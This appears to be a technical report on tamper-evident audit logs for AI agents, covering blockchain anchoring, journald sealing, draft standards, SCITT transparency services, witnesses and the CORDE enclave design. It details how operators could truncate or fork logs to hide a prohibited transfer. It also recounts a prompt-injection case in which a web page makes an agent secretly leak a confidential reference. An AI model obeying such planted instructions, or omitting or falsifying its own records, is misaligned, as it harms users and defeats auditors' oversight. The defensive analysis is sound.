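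The length of the test log also helped detection. Its 10,000 events filled exactly 100 epochs of 100, so every event was in a sealed tree. In a log of 10,060 events, the last 60 would have had no sealed root, and neither the tree nor the anchor would have revealed their removal. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that their detection rates depend on the evidence available to the verifier, and that detecting truncation after an attacker has taken over the machine "requires off-host copies" of the log.

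The fork test recorded the original history with anchors, ran a forked history through a second recorder, and compared the second recorder's epoch roots with the anchored ones. Every forked epoch produced a different root. Without the anchors, both histories were internally consistent, so the verifier could not choose between them. A fork in an unsealed epoch would also go unnoticed until that epoch's root reaches the blockchain.

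### The unanchored window

When the auditor arrives, the payment log has 960 entries. Nine epochs are complete, so the blockchain holds roots R_0 to R_8, which cover entries 1 to 900. Entries 901 to 960, including the prohibited transfer at entry 940, belong to an open epoch that has no root yet.

The operator gives the audit enclave entries 1 to 939. The audit program recomputes the nine epoch roots and releases the last one with its answer, which is that the log contains no prohibited transfer. The auditor looks up R_8 on the blockchain, finds that it matches the released root, and accepts the log. If the operator had supplied only 899 entries, the program could not have rebuilt R_8, and the auditor would have noticed. The operator can therefore remove up to 60 entries without being detected in this example, and up to 99 just before an epoch closes.

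The auditor has to look up the root over their own connection. If the enclave requests it from the host, the host can return an older state of the blockchain in which R_7 is the latest root, and the operator can then remove 160 entries instead of 60.

Waiting for the epoch to close does not help, because the operator can drop the transfer, let the agent carry on with harmless work, and have the recorder seal the epoch at entry 1,000. The prototype does not prevent this, since the recorder is ordinary software on a machine the operator controls. The operator could also turn entry 940 into an approved payment and recompute the 20 entries after it. As future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the component that handles tool calls in an enclave, mainly so that the agent cannot easily bypass the recorder. If the recorder also ran in the enclave and used a monotonic counter, the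 operator could not restart it from entry 939. The counter would protect the last 60 entries, and the anchors would protect the earlier ones even if someone later reset the counter.

Without such protection, the audit program should limit its answer to "no prohibited transfer in entries 1 to 900, later entries unconfirmed".

How long the window stays open depends on how often the agent logs events. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume one event per second, so an epoch of 100 events stays open for 100 seconds. An agent that logs 10,000 actions a day fills an epoch in about 14 minutes, and one that logs 100 a day takes the whole day. For an agent that logs rarely, the recorder should probably close an epoch after a fixed time even if it is not full.

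An operator may also delay anchors on purpose. The agent keeps working when it can't reach the blockchain, so a deliberate delay could look like an outage. Only someone who checks whether anchors arrive on schedule would notice, and they would need to know the schedule. This is another reason to anchor at fixed times.

### What the anchors and the recorder cost

Smaller epochs narrow the window but need more anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test network, and each used an average of 91,800 units of *gas*, the measure by which such networks charge for work. At their assumed prices, one anchor would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum and about 0.23 cents on a *layer-2* network, which processes transactions more cheaply in batches and settles them on Ethereum.

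The costs in the table are for 100,000 events. The last column applies the epoch size to the payment log.

| Events per epoch | Window at one event per second | Anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 | Entries without an anchor in a log of 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 s | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 s | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 s | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 | 60 |
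| 500 | 500 s | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 s | 100 | $688.50 | $0.23 | 960 |

With epochs of 50, the anchors would have covered the log up to entry 950, including the transfer. At layer-2 prices, the recorder could anchor each payment separately for a fraction of a cent. To leave no window for truncation, it would also have to hold each payment until the blockchain confirmed the anchor, as Nimble's recorder waits for its receipt. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test this mode, and they note that the dollar amounts are only illustrative because fees fluctuate.

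A blockchain is not always necessary. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, it lets strangers settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. If the operator and the auditor have already agreed on a neutral party, a simpler service may be cheaper. An auditor appointed in advance could receive each epoch root by email. For the payment log, the auditor would have to keep nine 32-byte values safe until the audit.

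The recorder is fast. In measurements by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system takes 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log, so it adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. In their abstract, they mistakenly write that it "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, which are the totals. In a small check on 38 real events from a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds.

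The correction makes little practical difference, because a call to a bank takes far longer than either figure. Closing an epoch takes longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to build the tree and sign the blockchain transaction. This happens once per 100 events, and the 30 milliseconds do not include the time the anchor needs to reach the network.

### Truncated seals in Linux system logs

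The unanchored window is a version of a limit that designers of secure logs have long accepted. Bindschaedler and colleagues take their version of it from Schneier and Kelsey's 1999 work on audit logs. Once an attacker controls the whole machine, a logging scheme cannot guarantee that new entries are true and can protect only those written before the break-in. Truncation is hard to prevent even for those earlier entries, as a flaw in a widely used Linux program shows.

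The program is journald, the logging service of systemd, which most modern Linux distributions install by default. Since 2012 it has offered a feature called *sealing*, which is meant to protect old entries without extra hardware. Every 15 minutes, journald uses a secret key to compute an authentication code over the latest messages, derives the next key from that key, and destroys the old one. The administrator keeps a verification key on another machine. An intruder who breaks in at 8:35 finds the key for 8:30 to 8:45 and can derive later keys from it, but cannot recover earlier keys to forge older seals.

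Dörre and Ottenhues found in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* that an intruder could still delete sealed messages without raising an alarm. If no messages arrived during a 15-minute epoch, journald wrote no seal for it and moved on to the next key. The intruder could therefore delete, for example, everything after 7:00 and let journald continue at 8:35 with the current key. The verification tool could not distinguish the resulting gap of six epochs from an hour and a half in which the machine was idle.

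Such a gap is suspicious on an ordinary computer, where Dörre and Ottenhues note that epochs without messages are rare unless the machine was asleep. Many agents, however, are idle for hours, so an auditor could infer little from a gap in an agent's log.

The fix was to seal every epoch, including empty ones, and to mark the last seal of each. Journald also writes a seal whenever it shuts down, so one epoch can contain several seals made with the same key. Without the mark, an intruder could delete the later ones undetected. Verification now fails if any epoch up to the one being checked lacks a marked seal.

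MITRE's record of the flaw, *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), reports that the vendor sent "a reply denying that any of the finding was a security vulnerability". The systemd project later accepted the fix. According to the later version of the study, *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, systemd has included it since version 255, along with the fix for a more serious flaw that let an intruder re-seal forged old messages with the current key.

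The repaired version still cannot protect the epoch in which the break-in happens, because the intruder has that epoch's key. With the default setting, up to 15 minutes of messages remain open to truncation. This window resembles the one between two anchors, but seals are due at fixed times, so the verifier can tell when they are missing. If the last seal before a 17:00 audit dates from 14:00, twelve seals are missing, and the operator can't explain this by saying that the agent was idle.

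Sealing alone would still not be enough for an audit, because it assumes that the machine was uncompromised until the break-in and destroyed its old keys. An operator who controls the machine from the start can keep the old keys, or copy the first key and derive all later keys from it. To protect against such an operator, the sealing would have to run in an enclave with rollback protection and a clock the host cannot set.

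Dörre and Ottenhues also found that journald's verification tool did not check all the indexes journald uses to find messages quickly. An intruder could leave a message in the sealed log but remove it from an index, so that some filtered searches missed it. They recommend checking the indexes too. An audit program that reads every entry directly does not depend on them.

### What two draft standards require at the end of a log

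Two proposals from 2026 would standardise AI agent logs. Both are Internet-Drafts, which individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and which expire after six months. Neither is a standard. Both chain log entries with SHA-256 and address truncation only loosely.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a file that anyone can check offline. It contains the log, an optional signature, and a manifest with the number of actions and a *chain hash*, which is a hash over the hashes of all rows. Stone states that the format proves completeness, meaning that nobody has inserted or deleted actions. This holds for rows in the middle of the log, because removing them breaks the chain.

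The checks can miss rows deleted from the end of the log. The required check recomputes each row's hash and passes if all are correct, without comparing the number of rows with the manifest. The optional signature check verifies the signature over the chain hash stored in the signature file, but does not recompute that hash from the rows. An operator could therefore delete the last 21 rows of the payment log, leave the signature for all 960 in place, and pass both checks. Adding the missing comparisons would catch this, but the operator usually holds the signing key, so it could instead write and sign a new manifest for 939 rows.

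An operator might be able to falsify the log without deleting anything. Each row's hash covers seven fields, including the tool's name and the action's cost, but not the action's inputs or outputs. In the payment log, the account number would be one of the inputs, so the operator could replace the prohibited account with an approved one and every hash would still match.

A verifier needs the latest count or hash from outside the file, which conflicts with the goal of checking everything offline. Stone says operators may register a file with an outside transparency service but does not require it.

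*Agent Audit Trail* (AAT; Sharif, 2026), a draft from March 2026 that was revised in August, goes further. It specifies that each agent session should end with a close record containing a hash over the whole session and, preferably, the number of records. A truncated session would then lack the close record.

However, the close record is only a recommendation, and a validator checks its position only if the record exists. A session without one counts as "orphaned", meaning that the agent probably crashed. Monitoring software should then add an artificial close record that gives crash recovery as the cause. An operator who cuts the log at entry 939 would therefore leave a log that looks like the result of a crash. Counters have the same ambiguity. Sharif also does not list recomputing the session hash or counting the records among a validator's required checks.

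The August revision adds several safeguards. Three of them do little against truncation.

- For high-risk AI systems, a record must exist before the agent moves any money. The operator can no longer claim that the payment went out first and the record was still to come, but can delete the record afterwards.
- A record may carry a signed timestamp from an outside authority. This proves when the record existed. Since the timestamp is part of the record, it disappears when the operator deletes the record.
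- From a certain trust level upwards, a component other than the agent should write the log. This can be a gateway that the operator runs, so it protects against a dishonest agent more than against a dishonest operator.

The draft also recommends that operators store session hashes in a separate append-only system. If an outsider runs that system, it works like an anchor. But the hash exists only once the session ends, so a session that runs for weeks stays unanchored until then.

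The strongest provision is what Sharif calls two-plane storage. The operator keeps a searchable copy of the log, and every record also goes to an append-only store, which someone other than the operator should run, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor. The draft recommends comparing the two copies every hour or every day and treating any difference as a critical incident. In the payment example, the second store would still hold all 960 entries, and an auditor who controlled it would notice at once that the operator's copy was missing 21. A compliance team that reports to the operator would offer much less assurance. These are only recommendations in an appendix of implementation notes, so a system can conform to AAT while the operator holds the only copy of the log.

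## Transparency logs and independent witnesses for agent records

AIVS and Agent Audit Trail treat an outside copy of the log as optional. A third proposal for agent records builds on a *transparency service*, a party that keeps an append-only log of other people's signed statements and gives each sender proof that their statement is in it. Public logs of website certificates work the same way. If someone other than the operator runs the service, an auditor can compare the operator's log with the service's. But the service, or the host that relays its messages, can still show the auditor an old or forked log, which independent witnesses are meant to prevent.

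### Who signs what

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common file format for an agent's session. One record holds the user's messages, the model's replies, its reasoning where available, the tool calls and their results. The format is meant to work with registration in a transparency service and with remote attestation, which lets a reader learn which software recorded the session.

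The transparency service comes from SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, specifies it mainly for statements about software, such as component lists or security test results, but the service accepts statements on any subject. The combined scheme has three signers.

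| Signer | What it signs | What the signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Processor under the recorder | An attestation report | Which recorder program is running |
| *Issuer*: the recorder, or the operator itself | The session record | Who produced the record, and that nobody has changed it since |
| Transparency service | A receipt | That the record is in the service's log |

The attestation report is the least developed part. The format permits extra fields but reserves none for the report. Without a report, a correctly signed record can come from a recorder that the operator has modified. The format has a field that names the recording program, but the issuer fills it in. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele acknowledge that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries.

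The issuer signs the record as a whole, either when the session ends or at set points during it. Nobody can detect changes made before the signature. If the prohibited transfer happens in the middle of a long session, the operator can delete its entry before signing. In slides for the IETF's 125th meeting, the draft's proponents listed "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" among its features. The draft itself makes the weaker claim that a valid signature shows who produced the record but does not guarantee that the record's contents are true.

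### The status of the two documents

The SCITT architecture became RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), in June 2026. The IETF published *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (2026), which defines the format of the proofs, the same month. In late November 2026, the IETF's page for *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed the reference interface for transparency services as queued for publication. A receipt format for the Confidential Consortium Framework, which keeps its log in enclaves, was due to go before the IETF's steering group on 17 December.

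The agent format is at a much earlier stage. It is an individual draft by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, and its proponents presented it to DISPATCH, the IETF group that decides where new proposals belong. The first version expired on 29 August 2026, and the second is dated 31 August. The format also has many competitors. The SCITT page listed 39 related drafts, 15 of them with "agent" in the title. An auditor can reasonably build on the architecture now, but should expect the agent record format to change.

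### What a receipt proves

To register a record, the issuer and the service take four steps.

1. The issuer signs the record, or only a hash of it if the record is too large or too confidential to send.
2. The service checks the signature against the issuers it accepts and applies its own published rules, the *registration policy*.
3. The service adds the signed statement to its log.
4. The service signs a *receipt*, which contains an inclusion proof.

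In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the receipt contains the tree's size (eight entries), the statement's position (7, counting from 0), and the three hashes that connect the statement to the root. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service.

A receipt is evidence about one statement and one past state of the tree. A receipt for entry 930, issued when the tree had 930 entries, gives no information about entry 940. To link an old receipt to today's tree, a reader needs a consistency proof. SCITT services must support inclusion proofs but may leave out consistency proofs, so an auditor should check that a service offers both.

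A SCITT service may register statements in batches and return receipts later, but it must not release a receipt before the statement is in the log. Certificate logs are less strict. They first return a signed promise to add the certificate within a published maximum delay, so somebody has to check afterwards that they added it.

For an agent's log, the delay before submission is more dangerous, because the only copy of an entry is on the operator's machines and the operator can still drop the record of a transfer. If the payment tool waits for the receipt before sending money, the operator can't drop the record after the money has gone out, but every payment then has to wait for the service's batch.

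### Checkpoints and a consistency proof from 900 to 960

A *checkpoint* is a signed statement of the log's size and root hash at a given time. Suppose a transparency service keeps a separate tree for the payment agent, with one leaf per entry. The auditor kept Monday's checkpoint, for 900 entries, and today receives one for 960. The auditor can use a *consistency proof* to check that today's tree begins with the same 900 entries in the same order, without downloading any of them.

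The proof for this case consists of eight hashes, each the root of a complete subtree.

| Hash | Entries it covers | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–512 | 512 |
| B | 513–768 | 256 |
| C | 769–896 | 128 |
| D | 897–900 | 4 |
| W | 901–904 | 4 |
| X | 905–912 | 8 |
| Y | 913–928 | 16 |
| Z | 929–960 | 32 |

The sizes follow from the way the tree splits, with the largest possible power of two always on the left. The auditor first rebuilds Monday's root from the four subtrees that existed then (the formulas leave out the 0x01 prefix):

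root_900 = H(A ‖ H(B ‖ H(C ‖ D)))

If the result matches Monday's checkpoint, A to D are the correct hashes of the first 900 entries. The auditor then uses the same four hashes and the four new ones to build today's root:

T = H(H(H(H(D ‖ W) ‖ X) ‖ Y) ‖ Z)

root_960 = H(A ‖ H(B ‖ H(C ‖ T)))

If this matches today's checkpoint, the log has only grown. The proof is 256 bytes, and checking it takes ten hash computations. For a log of a billion entries, the proof would need at most 31 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

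If the service had altered entry 880 on Tuesday, C would have a new value, because that entry is under C. Monday's root was computed from the old value and today's root from the new one, but the proof contains only one value for C, so one of the two comparisons would fail.

### Two attacks that remain

The host can hide recent entries by replaying an old checkpoint. It gives the audit enclave the operator's first 939 entries and the checkpoint that the service signed when the tree had 939. The entries produce the right root, the signature is genuine, and a consistency proof from Monday's 900-entry checkpoint succeeds because the 939-entry tree correctly extends it. The service may be honest, since the host only needs to have saved the old checkpoint.

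A dishonest service can fork its log into two trees, both consistent with Monday's checkpoint. Entry 940 is the prohibited transfer in one tree and a harmless action in the other. The service gives the payment tool a receipt from the tree with the transfer and shows the auditor the other tree.

SCITT (Birkholz et al.) forbids forks but lets each service choose trusted hardware, a consensus protocol or cryptographic evidence to prevent them. Auditors can replay the log and compare it with the receipts they have verified. In the example, the only receipt that would expose the fork belongs to the operator's payment tool, so the auditor is unlikely to see it.

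The architecture allows one kind of rollback. If a service's receipt-signing key leaks, the service can return its log to a point before the leak, create a new key and issue new receipts. This is sensible after a real break-in, but a service that colludes with the operator could falsely claim a leak to remove entry 940. The auditor should therefore treat a change of key as a break in the log and ask for every entry the old log held.

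### What a witness remembers and checks

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a checkpoint after checking that the log only grew. For each log, it stores the log's public key and the size and root of the last checkpoint it signed. When the service sends it a new checkpoint with a consistency proof, the witness proceeds as follows.

1. It checks the service's signature on the checkpoint.
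2. It refuses if the new size is smaller than the stored size, or if the sizes are equal and the roots differ.
3. If the log has grown, it checks the consistency proof from the stored root to the new one.
4. It saves the new size and root to disk.
5. It signs the checkpoint together with the current time.

Step 4 must come before step 5, because a witness that crashed after signing would otherwise have no record of what it had signed. The witness also needs rollback protection of its own, such as a monotonic counter, because it will countersign a second branch if someone restores its disk to an earlier state.

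A witness needs only a few hundred bytes for each update and never reads an entry, so the operator doesn't have to show it confidential records. Because it doesn't read entries, the witness also can't tell whether they are true.

In the fork, a witness that has signed the branch with the transfer will refuse the other branch. A single honest witness is enough if the payment tool and the auditor both insist on its signature. If they rely on a group of n witnesses and accept any k signatures, the choice of k depends on overlapping quorums, as in ROTE. Two sets of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, and this must exceed the number f that may be dishonest and sign both branches:

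2k − n > f

With four witnesses and k = 2, the service could show one branch to two witnesses and the other branch to the other two, even if all four are honest. With k = 3, any two sets of three witnesses share at least two members. If at most one witness is dishonest, at least one honest witness would have to sign both branches, which it will refuse to do. One witness can also be offline without stopping the log.

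The formula helps only if the auditor knows who runs the witnesses. Four witnesses run by subsidiaries of the operator should count as one. The payment tool and the auditor must also use the same list, since two groups without a common member could each sign a different branch. The auditor should therefore choose the list before the agent starts work, and could run one of the witnesses itself.

### How old a witnessed checkpoint may be

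The timestamp in each witness's signature lets the auditor reject the old checkpoint. For example, the auditor might accept only checkpoints that three of four witnesses signed within the last ten minutes. If the host offers the checkpoint for 939 entries at 14:00 with signatures from 13:10, the auditor rejects it. Witnesses that have since signed a larger tree will not sign this one again with a new timestamp.

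To keep an idle agent from causing a false alarm, the service can ask the witnesses to re-sign the unchanged checkpoint every few minutes. A recent signature then distinguishes an idle log from a withheld one. The enclave usually has no clock it can trust, so it should release the checkpoint with its answer and let the auditor compare the times. With k = 3, at least two of the times would come from honest witnesses even if one dishonest witness signed a false time.

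A nonce from the auditor bounds the age of the witnesses' signatures more tightly than timestamps do, if the witnesses sign it with the latest checkpoint they have stored. The signatures must then be newer than the nonce, but enough witnesses have to be online for every audit. With timestamps, any number of readers can use the same signature.

Neither method helps if the service never shows the witnesses the larger tree. The service could give the payment tool a receipt from a tree of 940 entries while still asking the witnesses to sign the tree of 939. The payment tool should therefore release the money only after it receives a checkpoint that covers entry 940 and has k witness signatures. A service that hid the entry from the witnesses could then only block the payment.

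Choosing a service that conforms to SCITT does not by itself give an operator independent witnesses. The architecture defines roles for issuers, services, readers and auditors, but not for witnesses, and no title on the IETF's SCITT page in November mentioned them. Shiina and colleagues refer to C2SP for witness specifications. C2SP is a community project that publishes cryptographic specifications outside the IETF. For now, an auditor who wants witnesses for an agent's log must find a service that already uses them or arrange them separately.

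### A receipt for every entry, and no receipt for the missing one

Suppose the operator registers every entry except the transfer. The tree has 959 entries, each with a valid receipt, and the witnesses have just signed its root. Everything verifies, because nothing in the tree refers to the withheld entry.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can refuse to register statements or submit only some of them. They advise rejecting any statement without a receipt from a trusted service. That protects a customer deciding whether to rely on a statement, but not an auditor, because the operator will never show the auditor the statements it withheld.

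*Disclosure Evidence* (2026), an individual draft for SCITT, addresses the same problem for data that customers access through a gateway. The gateway issues a receipt for each access, but a client who goes straight to the data source gets no receipt, and nothing in the chain of receipts reveals this. The draft therefore has the data source keep its own counts to compare with the receipts. If a count resets during the period, the comparison must fail rather than produce a clean report. The limits are much the same as for an agent's log. A later version of *Disclosure Evidence* notes that a truncated set of receipts still verifies, and that one party often runs both the gateway and the data source and can suppress the counts.

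Numbering an agent's entries consecutively reveals some missing entries. The recorder puts each entry's number in the signed part of its statement. A program then collects every statement under the agent's name and checks that the numbers run from 1 to 960 without gaps or repeats. If the operator registers entry 941 but withholds 940, the program detects the gap. The numbers are particularly useful in a log that many companies share, because the agent's entries are scattered among other statements and SCITT does not guarantee that the log's order matches the order in which issuers signed.

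The service could also enforce the numbering. SCITT allows a registration policy to take the current state of the log into account, so a service could refuse entry 941 until it has entry 940, but the architecture does not require this. The agent format from Birkholz, Heldt and Steele keeps the entries within one record in order. It defines no sequence number and no link from one record to the next, though an implementer could add both in its open fields. Without them, an operator could leave out an entire session without creating a gap.

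Numbers assigned by the operator are of little use, because the operator can withhold the transfer and give the number 940 to the next harmless action. The recorder must assign the numbers in an enclave, using a counter the operator cannot reset. The auditor must also know in advance which identifier the agent's statements carry. SCITT groups statements by an identifier called the *subject*, which the issuer chooses, so an operator could register the transfer under another subject that nobody thinks to search.

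The program also cannot tell from the numbers whether entries are missing from the end of the log. If the highest number is 939, the program needs a recently witnessed checkpoint and must read every entry in that tree to confirm that the service holds nothing later for this agent. Even this shows only that no later entry was registered, since a transfer that bypasses the recorder never gets a number.

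### Witnesses, an enclave or a public blockchain

Witnesses spread trust over several organisations, which can include the auditor. Detecting forks then doesn't depend on the hardware that runs the log, because even an operator with complete control of the service cannot get enough honest signatures for two branches. However, somebody has to recruit independent organisations, keep them online and pay for their work, and the log stalls if too many are unavailable.

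A log in an enclave, such as Nimble, avoids this and is faster and simpler to run. But the reader then relies on the chip's manufacturer and on whoever has physical access to the machines.

A public blockchain needs no group chosen in advance, and its commitments survive if the operator goes out of business. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, many of the cheaper layer-2 networks depend on a single *sequencer*, the machine that orders transactions, which can delay an anchor if it fails or rejects a transaction. Users can submit transactions through the underlying chain instead. The blockchain stores only the commitment, so the operator and the auditor must still agree separately on who keeps the records and who may read them.

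Most audits of an AI company's agent probably don't need a blockchain, because a regulator, a customer or a contract will have named the auditor in advance. Three or four witnesses, including the auditor, seem a better choice in that case.

These choices can be combined. A service in an enclave can send its checkpoints to witnesses, which would expose a fork if someone broke the enclave. An issuer may also register the same statement with several SCITT services. If the payment tool requires receipts from two unrelated services and the auditor reads both logs, the services would have to collude to hide the transfer.

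### What hashes of confidential records reveal

An operator may accept outside logging only if the service never receives customer data, and SCITT allows an issuer to register a hash in place of the record. A hash cannot be reversed, but anyone who has it can hash guesses at the record and look for a match. If the record contains only the amount and recipient of a payment, with 10,000 possible suppliers and amounts of up to 10,000 euros in steps of one cent, there are ten billion combinations. A modern graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could identify the payment within seconds or minutes.

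The recorder can prevent this by adding a random 32-byte value to each record before hashing it. The operator keeps the value with the record and gives both to the audit enclave, which can then recompute the hash. Outsiders don't have the value, so they can't check guesses about the record against its hash. This also helps when the operator has to erase personal data, because once the record and its random value are gone, no one can learn the record's contents from the hash left in the log.

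Bindschaedler and colleagues claim that a verifier who checks an event's record without its payload learns nothing about the content. The record shows the tool's name and the time in readable form, and it contains an ordinary hash of the unencrypted payload, so the claim holds only for payloads that are hard to guess. Many will be, since each contains eight fields, but adding a random value to each would remove the doubt. Inclusion proofs have a related weakness, because the proof for one entry contains the hash of its neighbour, which in a shared log may belong to another company.

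Other information leaks even if nobody can guess a single record. Birkholz and colleagues warn that analyzing the stored metadata could reveal the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its software. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele say that agent records can reveal the frequency and length of conversations, the types of tools, error rates and the timing of outside events. Session identifiers can link records over long periods, and a reader can match copies of the same record by their signatures.

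Sequence numbers worsen this leak, because anyone who reads the log can see how many actions the agent has taken. A competitor might infer from a burst of entries that a company is closing a deal. The operator can keep the entries in a private log and register only its head and length, at fixed times. Outsiders would then learn the length at each interval but not the time of each action. If the operator encrypts the length for the auditor, outsiders would not learn the length either. Registering at fixed times leaves the newest entries without outside protection for longer, unless the recorder also registers the head before each payment.

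## CORDE: committing a record before the agent's data leaves

If a recorder registers each entry outside the operator's control before the agent acts, the operator cannot cut off recent entries. CORDE (Confine-OR-Declare Enforcement), which Shiina and colleagues described in November 2026, works this way for everything an agent sends out. It runs the agent in one enclave and a ledger in another. A request can leave the agent's enclave only after the ledger confirms that it has stored a record, called a *declaration*, of the request's exact contents, its recipient and the reason for it.

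CORDE is meant to protect privacy. Someone who gives an agent confidential information may want to know later who else received it, including the company that runs the agent. That company also runs the ledger and, like the operator in an audit, could gain from hiding a declaration. CORDE's rule covers whatever the user typed and anything the agent derives from it, such as a search query or a summary.

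### One outgoing request

Shiina and colleagues use invented data to demonstrate the problem. A user gives the agent a confidential support reference and tells it not to send the reference to any outside service. Later the user asks for a cafe's opening hours. The cafe's web page contains an instruction to open a second address that includes the reference and not to mention this step. The agent complies, and its answer contains only the opening hours.

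Both web requests go through the same steps.

1. The language model proposes a tool call, here to open a web address. The *agent runtime*, the program that runs the agent inside its enclave, writes a declaration with the user's identity, the recipient, the reason and the full call.
2. The runtime checks that the declaration reproduces the data exactly and sends it to the ledger over an encrypted channel.
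3. The ledger gives the declaration the next number in that user's series and *commits* it, which makes it a permanent part of the log.
4. The ledger confirms the commit.
5. The runtime sends the declared data to the declared recipient.
6. The reply counts as the user's data too, so the agent cannot pass it on without another declaration.

If the confirmation in step 4 never arrives, the request stays inside.

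CORDE did not prevent this leak, but the user could find it. The second declaration contained the whole address, including the secret reference. Its stated reason, "execute the model-selected external tool", would fit almost any call, so the contents and recipient are much better evidence. The user then sent the provider a summary with the reference blanked out. A second agent read the saved conversation inside the enclave and traced the leak to the web page. Its report omitted the secret, and the runtime declared the report before the provider received it.

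The runtime must not contain a path that skips steps 2 to 4. CORDE's programming library wraps user data so that ordinary code cannot read it outside marked blocks. The functions that send data out accept only values that the library has marked as declared, which it does after the ledger's confirmation. Each declared value can go out once, and only to the recipient in its record. A separate checker searches the marked blocks, and the library code they call, for other ways data could leave, such as writing to a file or a network connection. It examined 41,622 low-level statements in just under eight minutes.

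This check does not cover some components, including the software that runs the language model, the login system and the code that talks to the ledger. Users have to review these themselves or rely on someone who has.

### Four requirements on two enclaves

Shiina and colleagues derive seven properties, three for the runtime and four for the ledger. In the table, pk_L is the public half of the ledger's signing key, and M_I and M_L are the expected measurements of the runtime and the ledger.

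| Requirement | What the runtime must do | What the ledger must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commit before disclosure | Send nothing out before the ledger confirms a matching declaration | Confirm a declaration only after committing it |
| Complete read | Nothing | Return, unaltered, every declaration committed for the user before the read began |
| Fixed ledger key | Use only a ledger with measurement M_L and key pk_L, and report both correctly to anyone who asks | Generate the key pair internally, keep the private half inside, and sign every response under it |
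| Protected conversations | Never export the key that encrypts saved conversations | Release that key only to a runtime with measurement M_I that uses the same ledger |

The last two requirements go beyond what a rollback-protected log provides, because they tie the log to the program that writes to it.

### Two genuine ledgers and one hidden transfer

Suppose the payment agent runs on CORDE, and the operator starts two copies of the ledger program, A and B. The runtime writes 960 declarations to A, and the 940th is for the prohibited transfer. When a reader arrives, the operator connects the reader to B.

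B runs the agreed code, so its attestation is correct. If B is empty, it reports that this user has no declarations, which is true of the records B holds. The operator could make B more convincing by running a second agent on harmless tasks and sending its declarations to B. Every record in B would then verify, and no numbers would be missing. Rollback protection would not reveal the deception, because neither ledger has lost an entry. Independent witnesses alone would not reveal it either, because each log only grows.

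The ledgers do have different keys, because each one generates its own pair when it starts. CORDE uses the key as the log's identity.

1. Before sending any data, the user opens an encrypted channel to the runtime, tied to its attestation, and checks that its measurement is M_I.
2. The runtime reports the ledger measurement and key it uses. Both stay fixed for as long as that instance runs. The user notes A's key.
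3. When the user later reads the declarations, the user checks every signature against A's key. Anything from B fails.

Checking the runtime's measurement does not replace step 2. In the prototype, a small program in front of each service, called a *proxy*, receives the ledger's key and the expected measurements as settings at startup. The key could not be part of the runtime's code because it does not exist until the ledger starts. The two proxies compare a hash of their settings over an attested connection and pass no traffic if the hashes differ.

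An operator could also try to switch a saved conversation to ledger B. After the user goes offline, the operator would load the conversation into a new runtime that writes to B, and the agent would disclose data from there. The user checked only the original runtime and would not know about the new one. CORDE prevents this because ledger A holds the conversation's encryption key and does not release it to a runtime that uses B.

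### Checking every number from 1 to n

A complete read uses two kinds of signed evidence, one for the length of the user's series and one for each record.

1. The reader sends a nonce, N.
2. The ledger fixes a snapshot that includes every declaration committed for this user before the request began. It signs the user's identity, N and the latest sequence number, n.
3. The reader collects the records. Each one comes with signed evidence that ties its contents to the user and to its number.
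4. The reader checks all the signatures under pk_L, checks N, and confirms that every number from 1 to n is present.

For the payment agent, n is 960. If the host withholds the last 21 records, the reader has a signed n of 960 but records only up to 939. If the host returns an old signed answer with n = 939, that answer has the wrong nonce. If the host replaces record 940 with a harmless one, it needs signed evidence that the harmless record is number 940, which the ledger never issued.

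The records can therefore travel through machines that the reader does not trust. An intermediary can block the read but cannot pass off a partial set as complete. Nimble would return the latest log head, from which a reader recomputes the whole chain. In CORDE, the reader can also check one record on its own, which helps in a dispute over a single payment.

### The Confidential Consortium Framework underneath

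CORDE's ledger is an application on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), an open-source platform from Microsoft that runs one service on several enclaves. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) explains how the enclaves, called *nodes*, keep a common log. One node, the *primary*, executes requests and appends the results to the log, and the other nodes, the *backups*, copy it. At intervals the primary signs the root of a Merkle tree over the whole log and appends the signature as a separate entry. An entry is committed when a later signature entry has reached a majority of the nodes, two of three in CORDE's tests.

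If the primary fails, the remaining nodes elect a new one. A node votes only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own. Any two majorities overlap, as in ROTE and Nimble, so a candidate that lacks a committed entry cannot win.

CCF doesn't need a counter to protect against rollback, because it never lets a crashed node resume from its disk. The node rejoins as a new member with a new key and catches up from the nodes that kept running.

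Two of CCF's defaults would break CORDE's requirements. The first is that CCF answers a request as soon as the primary has executed it, before the backups have a copy. The entry is then *pending*, and later becomes *committed*, or *invalid* if it is lost when the primary fails. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* that early SGX enclaves had only 128 MB of memory, too little to hold many answers back until commit.

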